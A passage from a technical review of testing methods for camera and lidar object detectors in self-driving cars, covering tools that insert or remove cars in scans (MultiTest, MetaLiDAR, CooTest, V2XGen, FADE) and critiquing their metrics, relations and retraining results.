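Even with better relations, the shares would show correlation, not cause, as the paper acknowledges. For example, the detector's box may shift just enough to cut off a digit on a speed sign while its IoU stays above 0.9. The classifier then misreads the sign, and the error is counted as the classifier's. To find the cause, a tester could give the classifier the original box on the altered image and see whether it still misreads the sign.

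### Versions, confirmation and changes to the software

| System | What is known about the product | Evidence that violations are faults | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's camera module | Public software; a YOLO model from before version 7.0 | Example pictures | None reported |
| Detectors in *TigAug* | Four public designs, trained for the test | Human labels | No maker involved |
| Industrial road detector | Described only as "industrial" | Comparison with reference models | None known |
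| Railway system in *SETA* | Detector design named; system described in 2021 | Comparison with the unaltered output | None reported |

*TigAug* is the easiest of these experiments to repeat, because its code and settings are public, but it does not test a product. An outsider could repeat the Apollo test only roughly, because the description "before version 7.0" covers several releases. The industrial study is closest to a product in commercial use, but it does not give the detector's name or version, so nobody outside the project can check whether a later release still has these weaknesses.

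No maker is known to have changed its software because of any of these tests. In its reply to the 2018 lidar report, Baidu suggested retraining but did not announce a change, and the confirmation that Han and Zhou received is not evidence of a repair. Apollo replaced the YOLO model that Zhang tested, but Zhang does not connect the replacement with any test. Running the brightness tests on the newer model would show whether it has the same problem.

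## From 2022: Adding, moving and removing objects and points in lidar scans

The brightness tests of Apollo's cameras changed only the surroundings of obstacles. Since 2022, testers of lidar detectors have changed the obstacles themselves by adding, moving or removing cars and pedestrians in recorded scans. A scan suits this better than a photograph in one respect, because it contains distances that a program can use to calculate which points an added car would hide. But the number of points on a car depends on its distance, so a detector may miss a badly inserted car that it would have found on a real road.

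### Putting a car into a recorded scan

The tester first needs a place where the car's cuboid can stand on the road surface without overlapping another object. The car's heading should suit the lane.

The points can come from a car in another scan. A lidar records only the sides that face it, so the points from a car straight ahead that faces away come mostly from its rear. If the tester slides these points 10 metres to the left, the copy lacks the car's right side, which a real lidar would also record with the car at the new position. Turning the points about the lidar's vertical axis avoids this, because the lidar would see the same sides from the same distance, but the car's heading turns too. After a turn of 30 degrees to the left, a car 10 metres ahead ends up 8.7 metres ahead and 5 metres to the left, and on a straight road it would stand at an angle to its lane.

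The alternative is ray casting, which traces each lidar beam to the point where it would hit a 3D model of the car. This works for any position and heading. *LiDARsim* (2020) builds models of vehicles and streets from real recordings, casts rays at them, and uses machine learning to imitate the beams that return nothing. Systems that also have a camera need the same object in the photograph, and Gao and colleagues' tool adds it to both.

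### One car at 10 and at 40 metres

A KITTI sweep of 120,000 points from 64 lasers has about 1,875 points per laser, or one every 0.19 degrees. The lasers are about 0.43 degrees apart vertically. *SemanticKITTI* (Behley, 2019) notes that a lidar's resolution is especially low in the vertical direction. The table applies these angles to the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, seen from a lidar 1.7 metres above the road.

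| | Car at 10 metres | Car at 40 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Angle covered, width × height | 10.3° × 8.5° | 2.6° × 2.1° |
| Points in each row | 53 | 13 |
| Rows | 20 | 5 |
| Points in total | 1,060 | 65 |

A real car returns fewer points than this because some of the light passes through the windows, but the ratio is still about 16 to 1. A tester who moves the car from 10 to 40 metres must therefore delete 15 of every 16 points. Keeping every fourth row, and every fourth point within it, gives a result closer to a real scan than deleting points at random. The rows on the car are 7.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 30 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so random deletion would leave single points at 20 different heights where a lidar would record 5 rows.

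Testers who copy a car's recorded points can move the car away from the sensor but not towards it, because a car recorded at 40 metres has 65 points and the tester cannot recover the thousand more it would have at close range. Ray casting can move cars in both directions.

### What the new car hides

The editing program must also delete the points behind the new car. It can do this with a range image, a grid with one cell for each direction in which the lidar fires. Each cell holds the distance measured in that direction. *AdvSim* (2021), which generates dangerous traffic situations for self-driving software, makes one range image of the recorded scan and one of the simulated car, and keeps the shorter distance in every cell. A made-up row of five neighbouring cells shows the effect.

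| Cell | Recorded distance | Distance to the new car | Distance in the edited scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 m | none | 32 m |
| 2 | 32 m | 12 m | 12 m |
| 3 | 31 m | 12 m | 12 m |
| 4 | 8 m (lamp post) | 12 m | 8 m |
| 5 | 30 m | none | 30 m |

The new car hides the background in cells 2 and 3, and the lamp post hides part of the new car in cell 4.

Hidden points also change what the tester can expect from the detector. Suppose the new car is 4.5 metres long with its rear 10 metres away, and a pedestrian 1.75 metres tall stands beyond it, 30 metres from the lidar. The lowest beam that clears the roof is 1.29 metres above the road when it reaches the pedestrian, so beams reach only the top 46 centimetres. The car reduces the number of points on the pedestrian from about 40, in eight rows of five, to 10, in two rows.

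If the program fails to delete the other 30 points, which the inserted car would block, the scan shows the pedestrian through the car. If it deletes them and the detector then misses the pedestrian, the miss may be excusable. The relation for insertion therefore can't just require the old output plus one car. As with fog, the tester can require the detector to keep finding an object only if it still has enough points.

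### Taking a car out

Deleting a car's points leaves a wedge-shaped gap, because the car had blocked the view of the road behind it. A detector could react to the gap, since in real scans such gaps often have a car in front of them. *AdvSim* fills the gap by simulating the same scene without the car, comparing the simulated and real range images to find the beams missing from the real one, and adding the simulated points for those beams.

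This works best if nothing else stood in the shadow. If the car hid a pedestrian's lower body, the scan contains only the head and shoulders, and filling the gap with empty road would leave them floating in the air. The tester should therefore avoid removing cars that partly hide something else. Moving a car means removing it and inserting it elsewhere, so it can introduce the errors of both steps.

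*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) deletes all points in front of the vehicle, behind it or on one side, without adding any in their place. Two other modes delete part of the point cloud or a range of angles. A tester can then require the detector to still detect the objects on the untouched sides. An empty half is more like the scan from a sensor that has failed or has something stuck to its cover. The dataset's description compares the empty regions to views blocked by large vehicles, but a lorry would itself return many points.

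### Checking the edited scans

*LiDARsim* tested its simulator by training detectors on simulated scans and evaluating them on real scans from KITTI. These detectors outperformed those trained on CARLA scans and came close to those trained on KITTI itself, although the simulation was built from recordings of a different region. CARLA's original lidar reflects its beams off a simplified hull around each car, which makes the cars look crude.

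That comparison covers whole scans made by one simulator. A test with an inserted car mixes recorded and simulated points, and a detector might react to the difference between them. Manivasagam et al. (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, examined which simplifications in simulated lidar affect a driving system's perception, prediction and planning. They found it important to model motion blur, the reflectance of materials, and the exact shape of other road users. Motion blur arises because other vehicles move during a sweep, so a program that inserts a moving car as if it stood still omits it.

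In *Point Cloud Recombination*, Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2025) avoid simulated surfaces by recording robotic targets with a real lidar and combining these recordings with other real scans. The program that combines the scans still has to get the distance and the shadow right.

### Tests with whole objects

Lin, Liu and colleagues presented *TauLiM*, a tool that inserts objects into lidar scans, at a software engineering conference in May 2022. They wanted more varied test data because existing datasets contain limited numbers and types of objects. TauLiM sets up the point cloud, filters coordinates and then inserts the objects. Its metamorphic relation links the original scan to the extended one and is meant to preserve the physical characteristics of lidar data. Lin and colleagues compared the original and extended datasets and concluded that the extended data were varied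 and could test a detection model effectively. Their abstract includes neither a failure rate nor the model's name, so it is evidence about the tool more than about any detector.

Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan had used a related idea for photographs in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*. They change a picture and its label together, as *ObjTest* does, so the changed label gives the expected output.

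In *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems*, Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum (2023) altered real scans to create situations that are rare in existing data. Their changes preserve "realism invariants", properties that a realistic scan must keep, such as the absence of points behind a solid car. Their program also works out the expected result and looks for errors that could affect safety, instead of reporting every difference.

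The study generated over 50,000 test inputs for five lidar perception systems and found errors that could have had real consequences on the road. The term "perception system" is broader than "detector" and includes lidar programs that label every point as road, car or person and draw no boxes. The study reports a low rate of false positives, which are reported failures that were harmless or mistaken. This is the most relevant check on validity, since impossible scans tend to cause failures that real scans would not. The study's software package, *Artifact* (2023), includes the tool, instructions for extending it and versions of all the tested systems, so outsiders can repeat the tests.

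*MetaLiDAR* (2024) reports the largest count, 181,547 "inconsistent behaviors" across five lidar detectors. It defines relations for inserting, deleting and moving an object, generates the follow-up scans with three modules, and uses set metrics to check automatically whether each pair of outputs satisfies the relation. According to the abstract, the scans look natural and retraining on them made the detectors considerably more robust. As with *TigAug*, the detectors may have learned to recognise traces of the editing, so the improvement is convincing only if it is measured on real scans or on scans from a different tool.

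### What the count of 181,547 leaves out

The first missing figure is the number of tests. Suppose the tool had made one follow-up scan per relation from each of KITTI's 7,481 labelled scans. Five detectors and three relations would give 112,215 pairs, with about 1.6 inconsistencies per pair. With 20 follow-up scans per relation, there would be 2.2 million pairs, and the same count would average 0.08 per pair. The detectors would look very unreliable in the first case and fairly stable in the second. For comparison, Speth and colleagues also tested five detectors and found a failure rate of about 9.6% by IoU.

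The number of inconsistencies also depends on whether they are counted per pair of scans or per object. A follow-up scan in which four cars disappear could count as one inconsistency or four.

Detectors such as PointRCNN vary even on identical scans, so a control run on identical scans would show how many inconsistencies are unrelated to the edit. As with diffusion editing of photographs, the tester should also put each scan through the whole procedure without inserting anything, because steps such as converting the scan into a range image and back can merge two points that fall into the same cell.

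The total can also include many duplicates. Suppose a parked van's score is close to the confidence threshold. The van appears in 30 sweeps of a recording, the tool makes 20 versions of each sweep, and the van disappears in half of them. That adds 300 inconsistencies to the total, all from one van and probably one cause. A tester can remove most of these duplicates by following each object through the recording and counting it once. This gives developers a list of distinct objects that the detector loses, and it keeps a long recording at a red light from dominating the total.

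### Changing the points on detected objects

The 2018 Apollo test scattered points beside the road rather than adding whole cars. Two more recent studies, which tested a range of research detectors, also changed individual points, but in other ways.

In *Hi-ALPS*, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025) tested six pretrained detectors on KITTI's validation scans: PointPillars, PointRCNN, SECOND, Part-A², PV-RCNN and VoxSeT. They changed a quarter or half of the points on every object the detector had found, without using the detector's internals. Random shifts of at most 1% of the diagonal of the object's bounding box, about 5 centimetres for a car and 2 centimetres for a pedestrian, made no significant difference to any of the six.

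Larger changes did lower mAP. It fell to about 75% of its original value when half of each object's points moved towards its centre, and to below 50% when the outermost half of the points were removed. Pedestrians were the most vulnerable class because they have the fewest points.

The result for small shifts seems to contradict Pham and colleagues, who found that similarly small shifts changed the number of detected obstacles. The studies used different measures, which probably explains part of the disagreement. A count changes whenever a score crosses the threshold, while mAP hardly changes if a box is still detected with a slightly lower score.

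Whether a detector should withstand the larger changes depends on which points are removed. Losing a random half of an object's points is like moving the object 1.4 times further away, so a detector that finds cars at 14 metres should still find a car at 10 metres after such a loss. Losing the outermost half is harsher because the car also appears smaller. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari argue that a person could still recognise the objects, but there is little left to recognise at long range, where the pedestrian at 30 metres would keep 20 points.

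They also measured how many of the objects found before the change were missing afterwards, which is Zhou and Sun's relation applied object by object. They ran everything three times, with new random changes each time, and the results differed by at most 3%. That difference includes variation from both the detectors and the random changes.

Their miss rates for single classes are less reliable. On unaltered scans, the detectors reportedly missed 81% to 85% of labelled pedestrians while reaching an AP of 51% to 60%. AP cannot be much higher than the share of objects a detector finds, so the two figures must cover different sets of pedestrians.

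### Newer detectors in 2026

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) compared two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. To make the changes in the table, programs with full access to each detector searched for the most damaging points to add, move or remove. The numbers are relative losses of AP on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, so a loss of 50% would reduce an AP of 80% to 40%. "People" means pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

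| Detector | mAP, unaltered | Cars: added | Cars: moved | Cars: removed | People: added | People: moved | People: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 35.9% | 85.4% | 10.0% | 25.9% | 36.5% | 23.9% | 17.7% |
| PillarNeSt | 66.9% | 32.2% | 20.2% | 24.6% | 54.8% | 38.9% | 41.1% |
| CenterPoint | 58.0% | 3.9% | 65.5% | 15.1% | 21.9% | 85.8% | 31.7% |
| FocalFormer3D | 70.5% | 7.8% | 38.9% | 20.6% | 31.8% | 81.5% | 34.8% |

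The newer detectors are much more accurate on unaltered scans but not consistently more robust. PillarNeSt and PointPillars both divide a scan into vertical columns called pillars. PillarNeSt loses far less accuracy than PointPillars when points are added to scans with cars, but more in all three tests on scans with people. FocalFormer3D and CenterPoint divide the height into cells as well, which gives them finer detail and makes them more sensitive to moved points. Chandorkar and colleagues think such detectors have partly memorised the exact point patterns of their training scans.

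Most of the errors were missed objects rather than invented ones. Chandorkar and colleagues considered only objects that the detector had found in the unaltered scan, and counted an object as lost if the detector then gave it the wrong class or a confidence below 0.15. On average, the four detectors lost about 70% of these objects when points were moved, 50% when points were added and 49% when points were removed. Raising the cut-off from 0.15 to 0.25 increased these losses by only four to seven percentage points, so few of the objects were borderline cases.

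These are worst cases, because a program searched for changes that would make the detector fail, and the effects of dust and rain are not chosen that way. When the program had no access to the detector's internals and could make only small changes, AP usually fell by less than 2.6%. *Hi-ALPS* found far larger losses without such access, but it changed up to half of the points on each object. Zhou and Sun reported that ten random points beside the road were enough to make Apollo lose objects. These studies show that newer detectors can still lose objects when points change, but not that ten such points would be enough.

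FocalFormer3D is designed to use information from the whole scan to find difficult objects. Chandorkar and colleagues believe that this design also lets disturbances at points far from a real object affect its detection. Scattering points outside the road and comparing FocalFormer3D with a detector that lacks this design would test the idea.

Objects within 20 metres of the vehicle were usually harder to hide from the detectors than distant ones, but not when points were moved. Denser scans did not help against moved points either. On the Waymo recordings, which come from a lidar with 64 beams instead of 32, moving points reduced AP for cars by 91.0% for CenterPoint and 88.5% for FocalFormer3D.

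The studies differ on which points matter most. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari assumed that an object's outline is decisive. When they changed half of the points, removing the outermost ones harmed detection most. Chandorkar and colleagues divided each object's points into inner and outer groups of roughly equal size. The two groups mattered about equally in most cases, but losing inner points did more harm than losing outer ones. The studies used different datasets, detectors and definitions of "outer", so the disagreement may come from the datasets or definitions rather than the detectors.

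Even when a detector still found the object, it often got the heading wrong. Heading was the most sensitive box parameter in the 2026 study, and FocalFormer3D's boxes were badly rotated after points had disappeared. A planner uses the heading to predict where a car will go next. A test that matches boxes only by IoU can miss the worst heading error, a 180-degree reversal, because the reversed cuboid overlaps the original perfectly.

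## From 2023: Tests of systems that combine camera and lidar

Most industrial driving systems combine sensors because a car that a lidar detector misses may still be visible to a camera. To test such a system, a tester has to change the photograph and the lidar scan so that both show the same altered scene. *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents MultiTest, a tool that does this. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) measured how bad weather, misaligned sensors and lost signals affect these systems.

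### Four ways to combine the sensors

A camera records colour and texture but no distances, and a lidar does the reverse. Detectors can combine them at different stages:

- Early fusion merges the raw data, usually by converting it to a common format, and one detector processes the result. Few systems use it on its own because it is inflexible.
- Deep fusion runs a network for each sensor, and the networks exchange intermediate values before any boxes exist. The detector EPNet works this way.
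- Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor's data and merges the two lists of boxes. CLOCs merges boxes from the lidar detector SECOND and the camera detector Cascade R-CNN.
- Weak fusion uses one sensor's data to guide the processing of the other's. FConv takes each box that a camera detector has drawn and searches only the lidar points in the wedge of space behind that box.

The fusion stage determines how an error spreads. If FConv's camera detector misses a car, FConv never examines the lidar points on that car. With late fusion, the result depends on the merging rule. A rule that keeps every box from either detector would recover the car if the lidar detector found it, but would also keep both detectors' false boxes. A rule that keeps only boxes on which the detectors agree removes many false boxes but loses any object that either detector misses.

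Deep, late and weak fusion also have to match lidar points to pixels. The system converts each point from the lidar's coordinates to the camera's using a calibration matrix, which describes how the two sensors are mounted relative to each other.

### Why both sensors need the same edit

Suppose a tester pastes a car into a photograph, 20 metres ahead, but leaves the lidar scan unchanged. The scan still contains points from the road and a wall behind the car, as if the beams had passed through it. This would not happen in a real scene, where even a life-size poster of a car would return points. A fusion system that discards the car because the lidar measured empty space there is behaving sensibly. A relation that requires the system to detect the new car would therefore be violated even though there is no fault.

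Gao and colleagues used MetaOD to insert cars into photographs and TauLiM to insert them into lidar scans. Because each tool picked its own position, the car in the photograph almost never matched the one in the scan.

### How MultiTest adds a car

MultiTest starts from a photograph and a scan that KITTI's sensors recorded together, and adds a car in five steps:

1. A neural network, CENet, identifies the lidar points on the road, and MultiTest builds a surface from them. Earlier tools fitted a flat plane, which can include pavements and central reservations.
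2. MultiTest picks a position and heading on this surface, and rejects them if the car would overlap something else.
3. It takes one of 1,674 three-dimensional car models and casts rays at it from a virtual lidar with the settings of KITTI's. It then removes a few points at random and adds a small error to the others.
4. The graphics program Blender renders the same model, in the same position, through a virtual copy of KITTI's camera. A second neural network adjusts the car's colours to suit the photograph.
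5. MultiTest deletes the lidar points behind the new car. In the photograph, the car covers only objects whose centres are further from the camera than its own.

The rule about centres can fail near long vehicles. If the rear of a 16-metre lorry is 10 metres ahead, the lorry's centre is 18 metres ahead. A new car 14 metres ahead, on the far side of the lorry, would cover the lorry in the photograph, although the lorry should hide the car.

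MultiTest excludes an existing object from the evaluation if the new car hides more than 90% of it, regardless of distance. By the earlier estimate of lidar points per car, a car that is 85% hidden keeps about 160 points at 10 metres but only about 10 at 40 metres. Under this rule, missing the car at either distance counts as an error.

### The relation and the search

MultiTest's relation is D(T(x)) = D(x) ∪ {new car}, where T adds the car to both the camera image and the lidar point cloud. The detector has to find the new car and everything it found before. Like MetaOD, MultiTest uses average precision to compare the outputs.

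Most positions cause no error, so MultiTest searches for those that do. It gives every altered scene a fitness score, 0.5·M + 0.25·F + 0.25·P, with these parts:

- M adds up 1 − d/d_max over all missed cars, where d is a car's distance from the lidar and d_max is the lidar's maximum range.
- F adds up the same quantity over all false cars, each multiplied by the detector's confidence in it.
- P is 1 − IoU for the worst-fitting of the remaining boxes.

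If the maximum range is 100 metres, a missed car at 20 metres contributes 0.8 to M, and a false car at 50 metres with a confidence of 0.6 contributes 0.3 to F. With a worst IoU of 0.6, P is 0.4, and the fitness is 0.4 + 0.075 + 0.1 = 0.575.

MultiTest tries up to five positions for each new car and keeps an altered scene only if its fitness has risen. It then adds the next car to that scene, up to three new cars in total. M and F grow with every error, but P cannot exceed 1, so the search mainly favours scenes in which the detector misses several nearby cars.

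As with MetaOD's guided placement, the error rate on the scenes that MultiTest keeps does not apply to real roads. In a trial with 50 scenes and up to ten positions per car, MultiTest found a harmful position for one car in 70% of scenes with EPNet and 92% with FConv. For three cars, the shares were 28% and 60%.

### How realistic the scenes are

Gao and colleagues compared five ways of adding cars to 200 KITTI scenes. In the table, image distance and scan distance measure how much the altered data differ from real data in the features that a neural network extracts, so lower is better. To measure consistency, they projected the new car's lidar cuboid onto the image and calculated its IoU with the car's box in the image.

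| How the car was added | Image distance | Scan distance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from another recording, random position | 106.13 | 148.24 | 0.31 |
| Copied from another recording, position on the road | 107.62 | 115.62 | 0.30 |
| Rendered, random position | 91.34 | 111.14 | 0.83 |
| MetaOD and TauLiM together | 65.57 | 133.61 | 0.01 |
| MultiTest (rendered, position on the road) | 86.89 | 88.87 | 0.82 |

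Rendering the car for both sensors accounts for the high consistency. The car's position hardly affects it, since a rendered car is just as consistent on the pavement as on the road. Even a perfect simulation would probably score below 1, because the projected cuboid is usually slightly larger than the visible outline of the car. MetaOD produced the most realistic photographs, but it adds only one object to each. With a single car per photograph, MultiTest's image distance was 62.53.

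Sixteen people with at least a master's degree in computer science or software engineering also ranked the scenes from four of the methods, leaving out the combination of MetaOD and TauLiM. Because they compared the methods only with each other, their rankings could show that MultiTest was the best of the four, but not that people would mistake its scenes for real recordings.

### Errors in five detectors

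The next table shows the errors in scenes made from 200 KITTI recordings, first with the guided search and then with random positions. Each number is an average of five runs. The first four detectors return cuboids and Cascade R-CNN returns boxes in the photograph.

| Detector | Sensors | Missed cars | Misplaced boxes | False cars | Fall in AP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | both, deep fusion | 49 / 31 | 11 / 9 | 9 / 10 | 10.25 / 0.52 |
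| FConv | both, weak fusion | 178 / 135 | 86 / 83 | 81 / 65 | 32.31 / 20.34 |
| CLOCs | both, late fusion | 153 / 90 | 24 / 25 | 39 / 38 | 22.64 / 5.77 |
| SECOND | lidar | 51 / 34 | 21 / 23 | 71 / 67 | 26.01 / 9.15 |
| Cascade R-CNN | camera | 90 / 75 | 80 / 56 | 4 or fewer / 1 | 30.09 / 20.98 |

Guidance raised the average number of missed cars for the four cuboid detectors from 72 to 108. It hardly changed the number of misplaced boxes (35 to 36) or false cars (45 to 50), which is expected because the score rewards missed cars most.

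MetaOD and TauLiM together produced an average of only 10 missed cars but 43 false ones, and MultiTest produced only slightly more false cars. Most of the false cars were therefore probably in the output before anyone altered the scene. The counts also depend on the definition of a missed car, which is one that no detected box touches. If the detector misses a car in a dense row of parked cars and a neighbour's box overlaps it, the error can be counted as a misplaced box instead. This happens more easily in a photograph, where objects at different distances overlap.

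CLOCs, which combines SECOND with a camera detector, missed three times as many cars as SECOND alone. One possible cause is its merging rule, which may drop a car that the camera detector misses. The comparison is only approximate because the guided search ran separately for each detector and kept different scenes. The gap was similar with random positions, where CLOCs missed 90 cars and SECOND missed 34.

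### Whether MultiTest needs human labels

Gao and colleagues write that the relation lets them check outputs without manual annotation. This is true of the relation as stated, because it compares two outputs of the same detector, and the tester knows the new car's true box because they placed the car.

But MultiTest's search algorithm begins by loading the human labels for each scene and uses them to calculate the fitness score. The definitions of missed, misplaced and false cars also refer to true boxes. The tool adds the new car's box to the existing labels, as *ObjTest* does for photographs, and returns a labelled scene.

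Tests that use labels count errors that the relation alone would miss. Suppose a scene contains five cars, and the detector finds four of them and also reports a car that does not exist. After the tester adds a car, the detector finds the new car and repeats the false one, but misses one of the four it found before. Checking the relation reveals one failure, the newly missed car. Comparing the output with the labels reveals three faults: the newly missed car, the car the detector never found and the false one. The counts in the table are therefore better evidence of faults than a count of violations would be, but they include errors that the new car did not cause.

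A tester could run MultiTest on unlabelled recordings by treating the detector's output on the original scene as the labels. The search would then look for changes in that output. It would never count a car that the detector had always missed, and it would count a false detection that disappeared as a missed car. Retraining on these labels would be risky, because the detector would learn from its own mistakes. MultiTest mainly saves work by producing many labelled scenes from one, without further annotation.

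The retraining experiment depended on these labels. Gao and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes for each detector, added 200 of them to the training data and tested the detector on the other 800. Average AP rose from 69.08% to 86.17% with guided scenes and to 84.07% with scenes from random positions, so guidance added only about two of the 17 points. As with *TigAug* and *MetaLiDAR*, some of the gain may come from the detectors learning to recognise the editing, in this case the look of rendered cars.

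### Bad weather and badly aligned sensors

The 2023 benchmark covers seven fusion systems, three of which are the detectors EPNet, FConv and CLOCs. Gao and colleagues altered KITTI recordings and divided each system's score on the altered data by its score on the original data. They used the same rain and fog settings for both sensors, for example 25 millimetres of rain an hour, so that the camera image and the lidar scan would show the same weather. The table shows this ratio for the three detectors, where 1 means no loss. The weather, blur and noise rows are averages over three strengths.

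| Change | EPNet (deep) | FConv (weak) | CLOCs (late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, both sensors | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Fog, both sensors | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Motion blur, camera | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Gaussian noise, camera | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian noise, lidar | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Lidar turned by 0.5° about the Y axis | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| No camera signal | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
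| No lidar signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fog did the most harm among the weather effects, but visibility was only 51 to 104 metres, so neither sensor could detect distant cars. The noise tests are more informative. EPNet hardly reacted to noise in the camera image but lost 29% of its score when the noise was in the lidar points, while FConv and CLOCs were affected mainly by noise in the image.

Small alignment errors can severely degrade detection. An error of half a degree in the lidar's direction displaces a point 40 metres away by 35 centimetres, and an error of two degrees displaces it by 1.4 metres, most of a car's width. With a two-degree error about the Y axis, six of the seven systems scored 0 and CLOCs scored 0.06. According to the benchmark's text, five systems failed completely, but its table shows six. The same error about the X or Z axis left the detectors with scores of 0.44 to 0.57.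 This is odd, because turning a lidar sideways displaces distant points as much as tilting it up or down, so errors about two of the three axes should be about equally harmful.

When the lidar data arrived 0.3 seconds late, the two tracking systems in the benchmark lost nearly 60% of their score, compared with 10% to 20% when the camera image was equally late. A car moving at 10 metres a second relative to the lidar covers 3 metres in that time. A system that reports where the car was at the time of the scan has interpreted the scan correctly, and could do better only by noticing the delay and predicting the car's movement.

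### Systems that fail when one sensor fails

A clearer fault appears when the camera signal is lost. CLOCs scored 0 without a camera image because its merging rule discarded the output of its lidar detector, SECOND, which needs no image. In MultiTest's experiment, SECOND alone had an AP of 89.09% on KITTI, almost the same as CLOCs with both sensors (89.37%).

A metamorphic relation could express this requirement without labels. If the tester blanks the camera image, the fusion system should still output the objects that its lidar detector finds on its own. The relation applies most directly to late fusion, where each sensor has its own detector. Requiring cuboids from the camera alone would be unreasonable, since all seven systems need the lidar for distances.

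Gao and colleagues repaired CLOCs by sending confident lidar detections directly to the output, and FConv by adding a network that uses the lidar data to propose where to search. With no camera signal, the repairs raised the scores by 0.94 and 0.99 respectively. With 10% of the pixels missing, they changed the scores by at most 0.01. Sending lidar detections directly to the output can also let through false ones that the camera would have ruled out, so testers should also count false car detections on ordinary recordings.

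Changing only one sensor's data is realistic when simulating a sensor failure, because a stone that cracks the camera's lens leaves the lidar untouched. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated such failures in Apollo. Their tool, FADE, models 16 camera faults. Seven come from damage, such as a broken lens or a camera knocked out of line by bumpy roads, and nine come from the surroundings, such as raindrops on the lens. FADE also models lidar faults, including a receiver blinded by strong headlights.

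FADE runs the same simulated drive with and without a sensor fault, and looks for drives that are unsafe only with the fault. Without this comparison, a tester might blame the fault for a collision that would have happened anyway. FADE searches for the most harmful faults with a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines promising settings.

Tian and colleagues reproduced more than 60% of the violations on a real vehicle running Apollo 6.0, which is much stronger evidence than a simulated failure alone. But Apollo's simulated drives vary from run to run, so one safe drive without the fault does not prove that the fault caused the unsafe drive.

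### Vehicles that share what they detect

Fusion can also combine data from several vehicles. A car behind a lorry could learn about a hidden pedestrian from an oncoming car whose lidar has a clear view. The vehicles can share raw scans, detected bounding boxes, or the features their neural networks compute in between. *CooTest* and V2XGen both test six multi-vehicle lidar systems on recordings from V2V4Real, a set of real drives with two connected vehicles.

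*CooTest* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses an invariance relation in which detections should stay the same when the other vehicle's data arrive up to 300 milliseconds late, the vehicles' positions are slightly wrong, random noise replaces part of the shared data, or there is rain, snow or fog. AP fell by 21% to 22% in bad weather, 16% to 20% when noise replaced data, 8.3% with delays and 1.8% with position errors. The system that shares finished boxes was the most robust to these changes.

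Invariance is too strict a requirement for fog, as it is with a single lidar. It is probably also too strict for lost data, because a hidden pedestrian may have been visible only to the other vehicle. Guo and colleagues therefore also count misleading cooperation errors, in which the car finds a real object with its own lidar but loses it when it uses the shared data. These errors are hard to justify, because the car could have avoided them by ignoring the shared data. The definition relies on human labels, so correctly removing a false detection does not count as an error.

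To find such errors, *CooTest* ranks altered scenes with a formula that needs no labels. For each box that the car detects without cooperation, it multiplies the confidence by the share of the box's volume that the cooperative system's boxes cover. It then adds up the results, divides by the product of the two box counts, n_car × n_coop, and prefers scenes with a low value.

As printed, the formula does not pick out the errors it is meant to find. Suppose the car finds four vehicles with a confidence of 0.8 each. If the cooperative system also finds all four, the value is 4 × 0.8 / (4 × 4) = 0.2. If it loses two, the value is still 2 × 0.8 / (4 × 2) = 0.2. If it finds all four and reports four extra boxes, the value falls to 0.1 and the scene ranks higher. The formula therefore favours crowded scenes and false detections. This may explain the results for V2VNet, whose AP was 53.1% on a random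 tenth of the scenes and 15.9% on the highest-ranked tenth, while misleading cooperation errors rose only from 443 to 587.

### Adding and removing cars from several viewpoints

*Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes V2XGen, which changes the cars in a scene. It calculates each new car's position in a common coordinate system, converts that position to every vehicle's viewpoint and casts rays from a virtual lidar on each vehicle. More than 10% of the new car must be visible to at least one of the other vehicles. To shift, turn or resize a car, V2XGen deletes it and inserts a changed one.

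When V2XGen deletes a car, it fills the gap by rebuilding the road and substituting a complete model of the same size for every object the car had partly hidden. This avoids leaving incomplete objects in the scan, but the test also alters neighbouring objects that the detector is supposed to still detect.

V2XGen's deletion relation can count a correct detection as an error, because it allows no change in the output apart from the deleted vehicle. If removing a lorry reveals a parked car that the detector had missed, the detector should now report it, but the relation treats the new box as an error. A fairer relation would require the other old boxes and accept new ones where the lorry had blocked the view. V2XGen avoids this problem in its fault counts because, like MultiTest, it loads human labels and updates them after every edit.

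Its search favours scenes in which the system misses objects that are hidden or far from the car but visible from or close to another vehicle. With the system that shares raw scans, the search found 2,067 errors on partly hidden objects, compared with 719 for random selection. The system missed 39% of the partly hidden objects in the scenes the search chose and 28% in the randomly selected ones, so much of the difference in counts comes from choosing scenes with more of these objects. A missed object counts as one of these errors if any part of it is hidden from the car, even 5%.

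After retraining on V2XGen's scenes, the six systems improved by an average of 6.4% on the original recordings. Testing on unaltered recordings is better than MultiTest's method, but the recordings were probably not new to the systems. Guo and colleagues made the retraining scenes from a random half of the test recordings. The systems' scores before retraining almost match those that *CooTest* reports for the whole test set, so the final test apparently included the half used to make those scenes. Even the other half would not be fully independent, because a random split can put neighbouring frames of the same drive on both sides. Using separate drives for training and testing would avoid this.

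## From 2020: Whether detection failures lead to unsafe driving

A missing or misplaced bounding box causes harm only if the vehicle drives unsafely as a result. Most detector tests check only the boxes, although a few, such as the simulated Apollo drives with faulty sensors, also check how the car behaves. Since 2020, researchers have linked detection errors to driving behaviour by feeding the errors into prediction and planning software, and by ranking them according to their likely effect on driving.

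### From a wrong box to a wrong manoeuvre

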